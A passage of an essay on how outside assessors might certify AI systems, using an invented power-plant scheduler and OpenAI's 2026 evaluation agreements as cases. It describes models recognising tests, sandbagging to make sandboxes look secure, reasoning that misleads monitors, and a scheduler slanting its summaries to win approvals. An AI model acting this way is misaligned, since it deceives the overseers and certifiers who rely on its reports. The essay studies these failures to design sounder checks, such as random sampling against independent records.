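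| The model seldom deceives users | Alignment tests | Considerable: this is its behaviour in tests | It recognises the tests |
| Training did not reward deception | Reviews of the training tasks and scoring rules | Low, if people do the reviewing | AI agents do much of the reviewing and miss the same faults |
| The model cannot reach the internet | Attempts to break out of the sandbox, its sealed test environment | Low, unless models make the attempts | The models do not try their hardest |
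| Nobody has altered the record of its actions | Transcripts in write-once storage | None after storage | The record faithfully preserves a false statement |

Developers can make a model's written reasoning more trustworthy. OpenAI, for example, wants to hide it from the automatic graders that score the model's work, so that training doesn't reward reasoning that merely looks harmless. But the Apollo study found models that reasoned their way to the right action and then took a different one. The models also used words in odd ways, such as "watchers" for human overseers. Some of these words had no stable meaning, so an assessor could read all of the reasoning and still misunderstand it.

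Under the guidelines, developers should also track evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block the run. This rule is sensible, but a team that wants to get below the threshold could train the model until it stops mentioning tests, which is easier than making the tests realistic. After that training, the model might still recognise tests without mentioning them.

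Even the evidence about containment can depend on a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape the company's sandboxes. These models probably find holes that people would miss. But a model that underperforms on purpose, a behaviour known as *sandbagging* that the Apollo study measured, would make a weak sandbox look strong. Escape attempts by human experts and an inspection of the network's settings would avoid this problem.

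Mowshowitz would welcome the guidelines as a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants companies to treat any attempt at misconduct by a model as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This would give certifiers a more useful record, because they otherwise see only the attempts that got far enough to count as incidents.

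Outside assessors have begun to check some of these claims. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about training is the most valuable to a certifier because Apollo can check it against training data and records of what the developers changed. The claim about detectable reasoning is the weakest because it depends on models writing that reasoning down.

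### The plant's yearly assessment

The assessor visits the invented plant once a year and enters 100 old cases into the scheduler. An attentive human planner would know at once that this was a test, because the requests come from an unfamiliar account on a single morning, the records are a year old, and no contractor is waiting for a booking. The scheduler has access to all of this information too.

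He could disguise the test by using the supervisor's account and spreading new cases over several weeks. This is worth doing, but OpenAI has found that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even tasks it copied from real use can be recognizable as tests, because the simulated tools return slightly inconsistent answers.

Road measurement suggests a better method. The assessor can choose 100 of the past year's 520 recommendations at random, without involving the scheduler. A separate program has kept copies of the summaries that the supervisor saw, and the assessor can compare these with the contractor's original test sheets. The scheduler can't have recognised these summaries as tests, because the assessor chose them only after it had written them.

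Suppose the scheduler slanted ten of the year's 520 summaries, about 2%, and the assessor spots any slanted summary he compares with the sheets. A random sample of 100 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the ten. If he instead sets 100 artificial cases, and the scheduler recognises 90% of them and summarises those honestly, only about 0.2% of his results will be slanted, and he has an 18% chance of finding even one. Comparing the 100 sampled summaries with the sheets takes 50 hours, at half an hour each, so the plant would have to pay for more than a brief visit.

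This method still misses failures that were never recorded on the sheets, so the assessor should also choose a few valves himself, preferably ones with postponed tests, and watch technicians test them.

### AI-written documents and familiar assessors

An AI system may also write the documents the assessor reads. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an AI-written safety analysis narrows what human engineers look for. They adopt its way of dividing up the problem, spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and doubt hazards it didn't list. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for review. For a care robot, an analysis might cover collisions and mechanical failure thoroughly but never mention that a user with dementia may not understand a warning.

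Siddique estimates that engineers who start from an AI draft spend 60% to 70% of their effort verifying it. An assessor with 20 hours would then have six to eight left to look for anything the draft omits. The estimate comes from a theoretical paper rather than an experiment, but it fits the earlier evidence that explanations anchor reviewers. Siddique also points out that existing rules for approving software tools are based on whether the output is correct, although the same tool can improve or damage an analysis depending on how people use it.

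He assumes that the AI system is honest but has gaps in its knowledge. The plant's case is worse if the scheduler drafts the evidence file for its own certificate, because its training rewards approvals. The assessor should write down what he expects to find in the file before he opens it. AI can then safely handle the formatting and check the list of standards. If he wants AI to suggest further hazards, he should finish his own list first and then ask a different system.

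That system should preferably come from a different model family than the scheduler. Leading models tend to make the same mistakes, and AI judges favour models that resemble them, so an assistant related to the scheduler may fail to flag a slanted file. Even a model from another company could miss the same slant. For a narrow question, such as whether the number of failures in the file matches the number on the sheets, an ordinary counting program is safer than either model.

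Using the same assessor for years creates a different problem. After eight years, the scheduler may have a record of every valve he has asked about and every explanation he has accepted, and it could use that record to predict his next sample. He has also signed seven earlier certificates, so a fault he finds this year may be one he missed before. The plant could delete the scheduler's record of past assessments and have a second assessor draw the sample. Replacing the first assessor would lose eight years of knowledge about the plant, which may be more useful than a new assessor's fresh perspective.

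The agreements at OpenAI involve the same trade-off. Apollo is sending six people into the company for four months, where they can see far more than an assessor working from published documents. But Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, and it cannot publish anything based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it. OpenAI can also ask it to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a finding and explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which is a valuable safeguard. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired still object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

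### Whether to certify at all

Some certifiers might judge only the barriers around a system and give no credit for its honesty. This is appealing because misleading people can't disable a barrier that works regardless of what they believe. An assessor can measure a vessel's strength or test an interlock, and the result still holds if the supplier replaces the model. OpenAI takes a similar approach during research, relying heavily on security and sandboxing because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

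But barriers also limit the work that people buy these systems to do. OpenAI acknowledges that alignment matters more as models gain broader access. No interlock can stop an advisory system from recommending the wrong dose to a doctor when that dose would be correct for another patient. At the plant, the barriers would still depend on tests that the scheduler plans.

Another option is to certify the system on condition that somebody keeps monitoring it. Like the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, monitoring measures real behaviour under conditions that no laboratory can reproduce. It can also catch changes that an update introduces after the assessment.

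Monitoring works poorly for rare failures and for failures that nobody can reverse. Suppose the scheduler slants one summary in 2,000. At 520 recommendations a year, that is one slanted summary every four years or so, and a monitor that catches half of them would take nearly eight years on average to catch one. People would be relying on the certificate all that time. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did at Anthropic. Certification with monitoring is therefore reasonable when a mistake does limited damage or when staff can correct it in time. Postponing a valve test often meets the second condition, since someone can still order the test next week, but restarting a damaged reactor does not.

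The strictest position is to refuse certification above some level of capability. If a system can recognise any test an assessor can devise, its statements and test results are poor evidence, and whoever wants to use it should have to prove its safety in some other way. Refusing certification can also force a company to disclose what it has hidden. Volkswagen explained its software only after regulators made this a condition for certifying new cars. OpenAI has proposed a related approach, in which limits on capability rise only as developers show that their safeguards work. The threshold is still undecided, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

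It is hard to decide how capable a system must be before certifiers should refuse it. They would probably have to measure capability with tests, and a system that can recognise a test may be able to fail it on purpose. Even a weak system isn't necessarily honest. Refusal also has drawbacks, because the plant would go back to a fixed calendar or to a human planner, who also makes mistakes, and some companies would use the system without a certificate.

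A better rule would depend on the evidence rather than the model's capability. The assessor could refuse to certify any use of the scheduler for which the plant has no record outside the scheduler's control. The scheduler could then recommend delaying a valve's test if the original test sheets are on file and the assessor can sample the scheduler's summaries of them. It could not recommend delays for the 30 valves whose results exist only in its own database, and the plant would test those every year until it had built up a separate record.
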